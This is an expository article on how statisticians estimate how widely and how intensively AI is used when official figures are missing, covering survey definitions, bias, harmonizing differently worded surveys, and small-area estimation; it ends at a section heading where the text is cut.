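# Estimating where and how intensively AI is used when official data are missing

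## What is being estimated, and where official figures stop

Statistics on AI use describe how many people, workers or firms use AI, and how heavily. National statistical offices collect some of these figures through surveys, and companies such as Microsoft and Anthropic publish others from their own records. Economic policy is the usual reason for wanting them, but people who monitor harm from AI also need them, because the number of accidents is hard to interpret without knowing how much AI is used. For example, twelve patients harmed after following a chatbot's advice would be alarming if ten thousand people had asked a chatbot about their health that year, but much less so if ten million had.

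The person who has to supply that second number, here called the monitor, may work in a ministry, a safety institute or a university. Often no statistical office has a figure for the country or sector in question, so the monitor has to estimate one. Before choosing a method, it helps to define exactly what the number would measure, since many disagreements about AI use turn out to be about that definition.

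### One economy, several true answers

The estimand is the exact quantity a statistician wants to know. For AI use, four choices define it: the unit (persons, workers, firms or tasks), which AI counts, the period covered, and whether to measure any use or the amount of use.

Imagine a country of 100 adults, 60 of whom work in ten firms. One firm has 24 staff and the other nine have four each. Between January and March, 40 adults opened a chatbot at least once, 30 of them in March. Fifteen people used one for their job in March, eleven in the large firm and one in each of four small firms. Workers completed 6,000 tasks that month, 300 of them with a chatbot's help.

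| Estimand | Count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who used a chatbot, January to March | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Adults who used a chatbot in March | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Adults who used any product with AI inside it in March, spam filters included | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| Workers who used a chatbot for work in March | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Firms where at least one worker did so | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| The same, among firms with ten or more staff | 1 of 1 | 100% |
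| Work tasks done with a chatbot in March | 300 of 6,000 | 5% |

All seven answers are true. A minister could quote the 5 percent and an opponent the 100 percent, and neither would be lying.

Published figures differ along the same lines. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that about 20 percent of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, while Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports 33 percent for people aged 16 to 74. These figures don't show that people are ahead of firms, because Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts a firm if it uses any of several AI technologies, including robots and text mining, but counts a person only if they use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

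Estimates also depend on the period they cover, but other differences can outweigh its effect. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, by the OECD's AI policy team, compares three estimates for 2025. Eurostat's figure of 33 percent covers any use in the past three months. Microsoft's figure, an average of 30 percent across a wider set of countries, covers six months. The team's own estimate, based on monthly visitors to chatbot websites, is 27 percent of the population. A longer period can only add users, so Microsoft's figure should be higher than Eurostat's if nothing else differed. It is lower, so differences in countries, populations or methods must outweigh the effect of the longer period.

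An estimate must also specify which kinds of AI it covers. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, convened a group of statisticians on household surveys. Its *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that a survey can only ask about conscious use, because people cannot report AI that they do not know is there. Surveys therefore miss little chatbot use, but they miss nearly all use of AI in credit scoring and in software that ranks job applications.

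### Adoption, intensity and dependence

Adoption is the share of a population (people, workers or firms) that used AI at least once in a stated period. Intensity is how much AI the population uses, in hours, conversations, tokens or tasks, per user or per head. (A token is the unit of text, about a short word or part of one, in which language models read and write.) Adoption links the two versions of intensity:

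use per head = adoption × use per user

In the invented country, the 30 people who used a chatbot in March spent a total of 120 hours on it. That is 4 hours per user and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 hours per adult. In a neighboring country, also with 100 adults, 60 people used a chatbot for one hour each. The neighbor has twice the adoption but half the use per adult, so which country has more AI use depends on which of these is the estimand.

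Averages also hide how unevenly people use AI. If five people account for 100 of the first country's 120 hours, the other 25 users average 48 minutes. Harm that can occur on first use, such as from a wrong drug dose, depends mostly on how many people try AI, while harm that builds up over long conversations depends on the five heavy users.

Official surveys measure the intensity of AI use only by asking how many days people use it. In March 2026 the US Census Bureau found that 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks, and that 24 percent of those had used it every day of the previous week, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count*. The European Central Bank's survey found that 52 percent of workers used AI in 2026, on average about three days a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to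 the study* (2026). Neither figure distinguishes a day with one question from a day with eight hours of automated coding.

Use is also different from dependence, meaning whether the work stops if the AI does. A translator who consults a chatbot fifty times a day may manage well during an outage, while a warehouse picker who has never opened one may be unable to work because an AI system draws up the picking list. Adoption figures don't measure dependence, which matters to monitors concerned about outages or about many firms relying on the same model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025) lists the EU's questions for businesses in 2026. They cover how a firm acquired its AI, whether anyone modified it and, optionally, what the firm uses it for, but not what would happen if the AI were unavailable.

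### Why a million records can lose to eight people

With the estimand fixed, an estimate can still miss in two ways. Imagine repeating the whole exercise many times, each time with a fresh sample. Bias is the distance between the average of all those estimates and the truth, and it stays however large the sample is. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The usual overall score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between estimate and truth:

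mean squared error = bias² + variance

The formula comes from splitting each error into two parts, the difference between the estimate and its own average and the difference between that average and the true value. Squaring their sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the estimate's deviations above and below its average cancel out.

Suppose that 30 percent of a country's adults use AI. A random sample of 400 adults gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error (the square root of the variance) of about 2.3 percentage points. Now suppose a browser company offers the monitor records on a million people. Heavy internet users are more likely both to use AI and to have this browser, so let AI users be twice as likely as everyone else to appear in the records. The share of AI users in the records will be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or 46 percent. That estimate is 16 points too high,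 even though its standard error is only about 0.05 points.

The estimate from the million records is off by about 16 points, which is also the standard error of a random sample of eight people. Ten million records from the same browser would still give 46 percent, with an even narrower margin of error around the wrong number. This example is extreme because it assumes that AI users are twice as likely to appear in the records. If they are only 10 percent more likely to appear, the records are as accurate as a random sample of about 500 people, which is a reasonable size but far smaller than a million.

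An OECD survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized businesses in 12 countries found that 61 percent used AI, while the figures in the OECD's official database are about 17 percent for small firms and 30 percent for medium-sized ones, as Inc. Arabia's *A New OECD Report Finds AI Adoption Rising Among SMEs* notes. Random sampling error would explain only about two points of that gap. Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026) call the sample non-representative in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, and firms that answer a survey on digital tools are presumably more interested in such tools than most. The two sources may also differ in what they count as AI and which countries they cover, so sampling bias may not explain the whole gap.

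Official surveys can also be biased. The Census Bureau draws the sample for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey at random, but only 10 to 15 percent of the firms it contacts reply, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's review of US statistics for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. If firms that use AI are more or less likely to reply than other firms, the survey's estimate of AI use will be biased.

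The formula also implies that a small bias can be worth accepting if it reduces the standard error enough. An unbiased estimate for a small region with a standard error of 6 points has a mean squared error of 36. A method that introduces a bias of 1 point but cuts the standard error to 2 has a mean squared error of 5.

### The official map in late 2026

Europe and the United States have the densest coverage among the official sources here.

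| Survey | Who answers | What it covers | How often | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU household survey | People aged 16 to 74 | Generative AI, any use in 3 months | Yearly; AI since 2025 | Eurostat |
| EU business survey | Firms with 10 or more staff | Eight AI technologies | Yearly | European Commission |
| ECB Consumer Expectations Survey | About 20,000 people in 11 euro-area countries | AI at work, days per week | Monthly survey; AI figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Cyprus Mail |
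| US Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms with employees | AI in any business function | Every two weeks | Goldschlag |
| US Annual Business Survey | Non-farm firms with employees | Detailed AI modules | Some years only | Goldschlag |
| US household pulse survey | Workers, for the AI items | AI for 11 work tasks, days of use | Every two months | Route Fifty |

The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind US unemployment figures, has no question on AI. A new annual business survey was due to include questions about AI spending in its 2025 wave, which would measure intensity in money terms. As of mid-2026, however, Goldschlag could find only its 2023 data.

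Official figures also arrive late. *Measuring how people use AI* (Attwenger, 2024), a presentation from inside Eurostat, gives the timeline for the 2023 EU household survey. Officials drafted questions in 2021, approved them in February 2022, published the legal acts that autumn, interviewed people in the second quarter of 2023 and released data that December. ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, just after the questions had been settled, and Eurostat first asked individuals about AI in 2025. The US modules have a similar delay. The one in the 2023 Annual Business Survey covered 2020 to 2022, and its results came out in fall 2024. Charts with a recent date may include older data for some countries. For its 2025 comparison of firms, the OECD had to use 2023 data for Canada, Japan and Switzerland, and 2024 data for Brazil and South Korea.

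Official surveys exclude whole sectors by design. The EU business survey covers manufacturing, construction, trade, transport and most private services, but not farming, mining, public administration, education or health care. Member states can choose whether to include firms with fewer than ten people and the financial sector, where supervisors do some monitoring of their own. The US Annual Business Survey leaves out farms and anyone who works alone. The main EU business figure therefore can't show how many hospitals or schools use AI, though much of the concern is about these sectors.

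Official data are also sparser below the national level. About 28 percent of the state-level figures in the two-weekly US survey are missing because the Census Bureau suppresses those that might reveal confidential information. For the 2027 EU household survey, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1864* (2026) requires governments to record only the largest type of region where each respondent lives; recording smaller regions is optional. The survey asks people how often they go online, on a four-step scale, but its items on generative AI use are only tick boxes.

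Coverage is patchy outside these places. Eurostat publishes individual figures for Norway and Switzerland. In the Western Balkans, its 2026 report has data on both firms and individuals for Serbia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, on firms only for Albania and Montenegro, and on individuals only for North Macedonia, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union*.

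In the rest of the world, household surveys rarely collect such data, the ITU group concluded in August 2025. The group compared nine questionnaires. Seven came from Austria, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, South Korea, Slovenia and the United Kingdom, and the others from Eurostat and the UN Development Programme. None came from Africa, the Middle East or South Asia. The group did not try to find every questionnaire, so statistical offices in other countries may also ask about AI use. Progress may still be slow. According to the ITU record of the discussion, when the subgroup presented its proposals, other statisticians worried about lengthening questionnaires that were already long.

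Private data have gaps too. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice*, an analysis of AI usage data, leaves out low-income countries for lack of observations. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft's worldwide estimate uses a regional average for some countries without enough data. The poorest countries have little data and probably use AI less, so an average of the countries with data will tend to overstate worldwide use.

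### Five families of methods

Researchers have five broad ways to fill the gaps. Survey harmonization converts answers to differently worded questions into answers to a single question, so that figures from different surveys can be compared. Small-area estimation makes the figure for a small place or group less noisy by using data from similar ones. Telemetry consists of usage records that devices, websites and AI services collect automatically. Researchers use it to count actual use among the users they can observe, then scale up to the whole population. Counts of computing power and tokens measure how much AI is run but give less information about who runs it. Imputation predicts a missing figure from proxies that tend to correlate with AI use, such as income, job postings or software downloads.

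## Making inconsistent surveys comparable

At the end of 2025, anyone asking how much of the US economy used AI could choose between 18, 41 and 78 percent. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Board, sets the three figures side by side. They come from these surveys:

| Survey | Who answers | What it asks | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | About 20,000 businesses a round | Did the business use AI in any function in the past two weeks? | 18% of firms |
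| Real-Time Population Survey (academic and Federal Reserve economists) | 5,000 to 6,000 adults a round | Do you use generative AI for your job? | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | 1,032 senior executives | Which of seven kinds of AI does the firm use? | 78% of the labor force works at a firm that uses AI |

Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, reviewed earlier US surveys and also found wide spreads, with rates from 5 to about 40 percent among firms and from 20 to 40 percent among workers. The surveys differ in unit, weighting, period, wording and respondent all at once. To convert one figure into another, a monitor has to know roughly how much each difference contributes.

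### The same answers, weighted two ways

Most US firms are tiny, but most employees work for big ones. Allen gives the distribution, shown here with illustrative rates of AI use. The two higher rates match those in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the two lower ones are round numbers.

| Staff | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI (illustrative) |
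|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

If every firm counts once, the average is

0.95 × 17 + 0.026 × 25 + 0.015 × 32 + 0.009 × 37 ≈ 18 percent

Employment weighting counts each firm in proportion to its staff, which gives

0.266 × 17 + 0.076 × 25 + 0.097 × 32 + 0.562 × 37 ≈ 30 percent

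In this example, the same answers give an AI use rate of 18 percent when every firm counts equally and 30 percent when firms are weighted by employment. The smallest firms contribute 16 of the 18 points in the first figure, and the largest contribute 21 of the 30 in the second. The real figures are similar: *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the Census survey and found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

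Allen thinks differences in units and samples are probably the biggest reason the three surveys disagree. Weighting seems to matter less, at least between the two firm surveys, because weighting the Census figure by employment closes 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78 percent.

The unweighted figure from the Atlanta Fed's executive survey supports the same conclusion. When each firm counts once, 69 percent use AI. Firms with 250 or more staff make up 27 percent of the sample, a far larger share than in the economy. But even with this mix of firm sizes, the illustrative rates above would put overall AI use at only 27 percent. The executives must therefore be reporting AI use far more often than Census respondents at firms of similar size.

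### Who answers, about what period, from what list

If a firm counts as an AI user whenever anyone on its staff uses AI for work, the share of workers who use AI can't exceed the share who work at AI-using firms. Among workers, 41 percent say they use generative AI. That is consistent with the executive survey, which puts 54 percent of the labor force at firms that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It is inconsistent with the Census figures, because firms that report using AI have only 32 percent of jobs.

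Coverage may explain some of that, because the Census survey leaves out government and people who work alone. But Bonney and colleagues also report that 23 percent of firms, or 41 percent weighted by employment, had workers who used AI in their tasks. Some firms evidently don't count a bookkeeper's use of a chatbot as the firm's own use of AI. Even 41 percent would fit the ceiling only if every worker at those firms used AI, so some undercounting probably remains.

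Some respondents may also not know whether their business uses AI. In the Census rounds at the end of 2025, about 10 or 11 percent of businesses answered "do not know", according to Allen. If all of them used AI, the 18 percent reporting AI use would rise to about 29 percent. Respondents' lack of knowledge could explain a larger undercount only if many of them confidently gave the wrong answer. Executives' answers may be wrong for a different reason, as Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

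The reference period seems to matter less. In the worker survey, 40.7 percent used generative AI for their job at all and 35.2 percent had used it in the previous week, a difference of 5.5 points. The difference is likely to be smaller in surveys of firms, because in a firm with dozens of users someone will almost always have used a chatbot in the past two weeks.

Businesses report more AI use when a survey lists specific technologies. Between December 2023 and February 2024, the Census Bureau gave businesses a list of 18 AI technologies alongside its usual question. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the list produced a rate of 8.8 percent, compared with 5.0 percent for the usual question. The list also covered six months instead of two weeks, so listing technologies can't explain the whole difference.

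Germany allows a cleaner comparison, because executives there were asked about a list of AI technologies much like the one in Eurostat's enterprise survey. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. In Germany, 65 percent said their firm used AI, while Eurostat's figure was 26 percent. The gap was widest for text generation, at 46 percent against 9, while for image recognition the figures were 15 and 7.

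The lists are similar, so something else must explain most of the difference. Timing may be one reason, since Eurostat collected its answers in early 2025 and chatbot use was growing quickly. Bick and colleagues also note that the executives had just answered a question about their own use of AI, which named Microsoft Copilot as an example. A manager who has just reported using Copilot may well say that the firm uses AI. That would fit the pattern in the German figures, although nobody has rerun the survey without the personal question.

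### One changed phrase

From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions". The measured rate rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

Real growth could explain perhaps one point of that seven-point jump, since the rate under the old wording had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month. The rest came from firms that used AI in marketing, administration or finance and had reasonably answered no to the old question.

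Charts that join the two series mislead. A consultancy's chart of the Census data, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, shows the national figure reaching 24.6 percent in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026. Measured from the old 10 percent, AI use would have grown two and a half times in a year. Measured from the first figure under the new wording, 17.3 percent, it grew by about 40 percent. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, handles this properly, leaving a gap in the line at November 2025 and labeling the two parts as not comparable. (Spending records give a higher figure again: in September 2026 more than half of businesses paid for AI, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).)

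Multiplying the old series by 1.7, the ratio of 17 to 10, gives wrong figures for individual sectors because the effect of the new wording varied by industry, as the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) observed. Allen's figures imply that manufacturing went from about 5 percent to 12 percent, and professional services from about 23 percent to 33 percent. Multiplying by 1.7 gives 8 percent for manufacturing, which is too low, and 38 percent for professional services, which is too high. Adding seven percentage points to each works better, giving about 12 and 30 percent, but it would overstate use in a sector where hardly anyone uses AI.

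### A crosswalk that failed its test

A rule for converting answers to one question into the answers another would have drawn is called a crosswalk. Its general form is short:

new rate = a × old rate + b × (100 − old rate)

Here *a* is the share of firms answering yes to the old question that would also answer yes to the new one, and *b* is the share of firms answering no to the old question that would answer yes to the new one. If the new question covers everything the old one did, *a* is 1 and only *b* is unknown.

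Before November 2025, nobody had a value of *b* for the United States. Bick and colleagues took the relationship from Europe, where Eurostat's enterprise survey covers both AI use for any purpose and use in production. About 157,000 firms report which listed AI technologies they use, and those that use any then report what they use them for. In early 2025, 20 percent of EU firms used AI for some purpose and 4 percent used it in production. Among firms using AI, 35 percent used it for marketing and sales, the most common purpose, and 21 percent used it in production.

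Across European countries, the share of firms using AI in production and the share using it for any purpose are strongly correlated (0.86). In early 2025, 7 percent of US firms used AI in production, and the European pattern predicted that 34 percent used it for any purpose. By October the production figure was about 10 percent, and the St. Louis Fed acknowledges that the same pattern predicts 45.4 percent for that figure. When the Census Bureau then asked firms about use for any purpose, 17 percent reported it.

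Ordinary variation between countries can't explain a miss that large. Any-purpose rates across the European countries have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a correlation of 0.86 leaves about half of that, or 5 points, unexplained. The measured 17 percent is more than three times that amount below 34 and more than five times below 45. Small firms explain some of the miss, because Eurostat leaves out those with fewer than ten staff. If the US figures leave them out too, the prediction from early 2025 falls from 34 to 30 percent and the November result rises from 17.3 to 19.4. Bick and colleagues call this adjustment modest, though it closes about a third of the gap between those two figures. The prediction of 45 percent is also weaker because no European country in the data had more than about 9 percent of firms using AI in production, so a figure of 10 percent lies outside the observed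 range.

Under the formula, the predicted rise from 10 to 45 percent requires that 39 percent of US firms with no AI in production used it elsewhere. Answers to the new question imply that about 8 percent did.

The failed premise was that the two US questions relate to each other as Eurostat's two measures do. Either US question may not match its Eurostat counterpart. The new one probably captures less AI use than Eurostat's list does, because it gives a few general examples, covers only two weeks and doesn't specify who should reply, whereas Eurostat asks for a manager responsible for computer systems. If a list raised the new US figure by the same proportion as in the 2023–24 test, it would go from 17 percent to about 30.

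The old US question may also have caught more than Eurostat's production item. If 10 percent of firms used AI in production and 17 percent used it at all, then nearly 60 percent of AI-using firms used it in production. Yet when Bonney and colleagues reported which functions firms used AI for, production was among the least common, and even the most common, sales and marketing, reached only 52 percent. Many firms had probably interpreted the old question more broadly than its wording allowed, perhaps because a consultancy or law firm regards nearly everything it does as producing a service. Bick and colleagues disagree, reading the Bureau's own testing as evidence that firms interpreted the wording narrowly.

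The test shows that European ratios don't convert one US question into the other. The 34 percent estimate of what Eurostat's questionnaire would find among US firms may still be right, but only running that questionnaire in the United States would tell us whether it is. The figures of 17 percent for the United States and 20 percent for the EU come from different questions, so they don't show that European firms are ahead.

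### Agreeing on the question first

The surest way to avoid a crosswalk is to ask everyone the same questions from the start, which statisticians call ex ante harmonization. Bick and colleagues did this for workers in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands.

The team modeled its international survey on the Real-Time Population Survey, which has run in the United States since 2020. The US survey takes its questions about jobs from the official labor force survey, word for word where practical, so that researchers can check its results against a much larger sample. For the international version, the team copied parts of each country's own labor force survey in the same way. Respondents then read a definition of generative AI that named three products and answered "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The team based that question on one that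 US officials asked about computers between 1984 and 2003.

Bilendi, a commercial survey company, recruited the respondents online, using quotas for sex, age, education, income and region so that each sample would resemble the country's workforce. The team dropped anyone who finished in under two minutes or wouldn't promise to give their best answers, and 3 to 8 percent of responses per country failed other checks. That left 34,499 workers in May and June 2025 and 20,916 in January and February 2026.

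In the 2026 round, 43 percent of US workers used generative AI for their job. The average for the six European countries was 32 percent, ranging from 26 percent in Italy to 36 percent in the UK. Because the question was the same everywhere, wording is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap. Workers' answers put the US ahead of Europe, while the headline firm figures show the reverse.

Shared wording doesn't remove every error. Bick and colleagues compared their results with Eurostat's household survey and found differences of only about 3 percentage points for France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but 10 for Germany and 12.5 for Italy. Eurostat's Italian figure looks too low. In April 2024, an Italian survey found that 20.1 percent of people had used AI in the previous month. A year later, Eurostat found that 19.9 percent had used it in the previous three months. The later figure should have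 been clearly higher, because it covers a longer period and use was growing.

### Repairing answers already collected

Most surveys already exist, with their own questions and categories, so their answers have to be harmonized afterward. The simplest step is to recode the answers into categories that both surveys can fill, usually the coarser ones. For example, US statistics separate wholesale from retail trade but the European classification combines them, so a comparison has to merge the US figures. Some categories don't fit at all. The European classification groups waste management with water supply, while the US classification groups it with office support. The mapping that Bick and colleagues use leaves US waste firms in the European category for administrative services.

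Results also need recoding when a survey changes its own list of AI technologies. In 2025 Eurostat added tools that generate pictures, video and sound as an eighth technology, and the share of EU firms using AI rose from 14 to 20 percent. A firm that used only those tools counted as a non-user in 2024 and as a user in 2025. To put both years on the old definition, a researcher would need to know how many firms reported using only those tools in 2025. The published totals for each technology don't include that number, and outside researchers can't get the firm-level answers.

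Reweighting changes how much each respondent counts, usually by a method called raking. Suppose a sample has 60 women and 40 men, but the workforce is half women and half men. Each woman gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each man 50/40, or 1.25. The researcher then adjusts the weights to match the workforce's age groups, which pushes the balance of men and women slightly off, so the researcher repeats the adjustments until every total matches. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that raking the US survey to official job figures raised the correlation between the sample's mix of occupations and the official one from 0.85 to 1.00.

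But raking can only correct for characteristics that someone has measured. People who join online panels for small payments may be keener on new technology than others of the same age, sex and education, and raking on those traits won't reveal this. The researchers therefore check outcomes that they did not use in choosing the sample. The US survey comes close to official figures on hours worked, earnings, time with the same employer and working from home. Its estimate of ChatGPT use also matches one from a survey that drew addresses at random and included people without internet access. These comparisons are good evidence against a large bias in 2024, when they were made, but weaker evidence about later years because AI use changes so fast.

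The Census Bureau has a similar problem because so few firms reply. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, the Bureau adjusts for non-response but, because it releases the data so quickly, does not edit the answers.

When a question changes, the best fix is an overlap period in which respondents answer both versions, so the monitor can measure how the answers to the two relate in that country at that time. The Bureau replaced its question outright in November 2025, so its published series has no overlap. Its two special questionnaires, one before and one after the change, help a little, but both asked about six months, while the main question asked about two weeks.

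A bridging sample does the same job with fewer people. The researcher splits respondents at random, gives each half a different version of the questions and attributes any difference in their answers to the change in the questions. Until mid-2025 the US worker survey first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked about use only if they had. In August 2025 the researchers gave half the sample that sequence and asked the other half about use straight away. Measured use was higher in the second group because more people in it knew of generative AI, while the share of those people who said they used it was similar in both groups.

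Suppose half of the people who say they have heard of AI use it. If 80 percent say they have heard of it, the survey finds that 40 percent use it. If 90 percent do, it finds 45 percent. The researchers suspect that some people said they had not heard of AI because they guessed that this answer would spare them more questions.

The team repeated the split in all seven countries in early 2026. They raised the weights of AI users in the group with the old sequence until its rates matched the other group's, then applied the same correction to the whole 2025 round, where everyone had answered the old sequence. This crosswalk requires much weaker assumptions than the one from Europe to the United States, because the two groups live in the same countries and differ only by chance. It still assumes that the old sequence lowered reported AI use as much in mid-2025 as it did eight months later.

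When none of these repairs is possible, the monitor can report both figures with their definitions, or pool them with other evidence and use a wide margin of error to reflect the disagreement.

### Any use and daily use

The US worker survey also measures daily use. Allen reports that in November 2025, 12 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job every day of the previous week, compared with the 41 percent who used it at all, so fewer than a third of users were daily users. Another national survey found a similar share in December 2025, when 33 percent of workers who use generative AI did so daily. Gallup found that 8 percent of all workers were daily users, but its figure is from the middle of the year and covers AI of any kind.

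More than two-thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, but on average for only an hour and a half a week.

Firm surveys measure intensity more crudely, by counting technologies or functions. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call a European firm's use extensive if it has at least three of Eurostat's listed technologies. The Census Bureau counts functions and finds that 57 percent of AI-using firms in the United States use AI in three or fewer. Both counts measure breadth, so a bank that runs every loan decision through a single model would score as a light user.

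The breadth of AI use looks modest among workers too. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. Adoption was above 20 percent in four out of five occupations but above 70 percent in only one in six, and no single task reached 70 percent. Because people doing nearly the same work differ widely in whether they use AI, an average for an occupation or sector is a poor guide to any one workplace.

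The international survey comes closest to measuring time. Workers said how many days they had used generative AI in the past week and picked a range for how long they used it each day. The researchers turned each range into a number: 7.5 minutes for "less than 15 minutes", 37.5 minutes for 15 to 60 minutes, two and a half hours for one to four hours, and four hours for anything longer. They counted workers who said "some days" as using it on half their working days. Someone on a 40-hour, five-day week who used AI for 15 to 60 minutes on some days would therefore have an estimated 94 minutes of use, or 4 percent of the week.

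On this measure, US workers used generative AI during 5.2 percent of all work hours in early 2026. The 43 percent of workers who use it spent about 12 percent of their work time using it. The US share of work hours is about double that of the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple that of Germany, France and Italy. The US adoption rate is only 18 to 68 percent higher than the rates in these countries, so comparing adoption alone understates how much more heavily American workers use AI.

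The level is less certain than the ranking. Ranges are rough, people remember their week imperfectly, and anyone who used AI for more than four hours a day counts as using it for four. The survey also asks about the worker's own time, so it is poorly suited to measuring work that an AI agent does while the worker is busy with something else.

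## Small-area estimation: borrowing data from similar places

Even a well-designed national survey has few respondents in any one place. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent of US adults use chatbots, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. The margin of error for the full sample is 1.6 points, but the sample averages only about 100 people per state and fewer than two per county.

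The American National Election Studies, a large national survey of voters, has the same problem. It had too few respondents in most states for researchers to directly estimate the effect of campaign contact there, according to *Causal Small Area Estimation with Survey-only Covariates* (2026).

Small-area estimation improves estimates for places with few survey respondents. "Small" refers to the sample size, so a state of ten million people with 40 respondents is a small area.

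### Direct, synthetic and composite estimates

A direct estimate uses only data from the place itself. If 15 of the 50 people interviewed in a county use AI, the direct estimate is 30 percent.

A synthetic estimate uses only a pattern found in other places. For example, if the monitor finds that places with more graduates have more AI users, it could estimate this county's rate of AI use from its share of graduates. A composite estimate is a weighted average of the direct and synthetic estimates. Statisticians call the pull toward the synthetic estimate shrinkage.

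With a random sample, the direct estimate is unbiased but varies widely from sample to sample. The synthetic estimate varies little because it uses thousands of answers, but it gives the same figure to every place with the same characteristics, so it is wrong for any place where AI use differs from that in similar places.

### Choosing the weight

The Fay-Herriot model gives a rule for the weight. *Development of a small area estimation system at Statistics Canada* traces the method to a 1979 paper by Robert Fay and Roger Herriot. The model has two components, which *Small area estimation using Fay-Herriot area level model* calls a sampling model and a linking model:

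direct estimate = true rate + sampling error

true rate = model prediction + local deviation

The prediction usually comes from a regression on characteristics known for every place. The variance of the sampling error depends on how many people answered the survey. The local deviation is the difference between a place's true rate and its prediction, and the variance of these differences across places is called the between-area variance.

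Suppose the composite gives weight *w* to the direct estimate and 1 − *w* to the prediction. If the sampling error and the local deviation are independent, the mean squared error is

w² × sampling variance + (1 − w)² × between-area variance

Raising *w* lets in more sampling error and less of the error from treating the place as typical. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

w = between-area variance / (between-area variance + sampling variance)

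If 30 percent of 50 respondents in a county use AI, the sampling variance is 30 × 70 / 50 = 42 squared percentage points. The regression predicts 15 percent, and true rates typically lie 4 points from the prediction, so the between-area variance is 4² = 16. The weight on the survey result is 16 / (16 + 42) = 0.28, and the composite estimate is 0.28 × 30 + 0.72 × 15, or about 19 percent. With 1,000 respondents, the same 30 percent would have a sampling variance of only 2.1, and the composite estimate would be about 28 percent.

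| People surveyed | Weight on the direct estimate | Composite estimate | Typical error of the direct estimate | Typical error of the composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15% | none available | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 0.28 | 19% | 6.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 0.60 | 24% | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 28% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

With 50 people, shrinkage halves the typical error. With 1,000 it makes almost no difference.

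The monitor has to estimate both the sampling variance and the between-area variance, and both estimates can be wrong. The between-area variance is estimated by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the direct estimates around the regression. If direct estimates from many places with 50 respondents each have a variance of 58 around the regression, and sampling accounts for 42 of that, the remaining 16 reflects real differences between places. The subtraction sometimes leaves zero or less, and the formula then ignores every direct estimate, however large its sample. The Fay-Herriot command that Halbmeier, Kreutzmann and colleagues wrote for the statistics program Stata includes an adjustment for this case.

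Sampling variances estimated from very small samples are unreliable. If none of 20 respondents uses AI, the usual formula gives a sampling variance of zero, so the model gives full weight to the survey estimate of 0 percent. Statisticians therefore smooth the variances, for example by calculating them from the predicted rate. In the county above, using the predicted 15 percent instead of the observed 30 would lower the sampling variance to 25.5 and raise the composite from 19 to 21 percent.

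Small-area models need good predictors as much as good formulas. The US Census Bureau uses these models to estimate poverty in every county, because its main household survey samples few people in small counties and has no public one-year results for counties with fewer than 65,000 people. The program adds federal tax data, food-assistance records and population counts, according to *Self-Tuned Rejection Sampling within Gibbs* (2025). Tax and food-assistance records measure poverty almost directly. No government keeps comparable records of AI use, so estimates of it have to rely on weaker predictors such as age. Weaker predictors leave more unexplained variance between areas, so the model improves the estimates less.

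### When the place really is unusual

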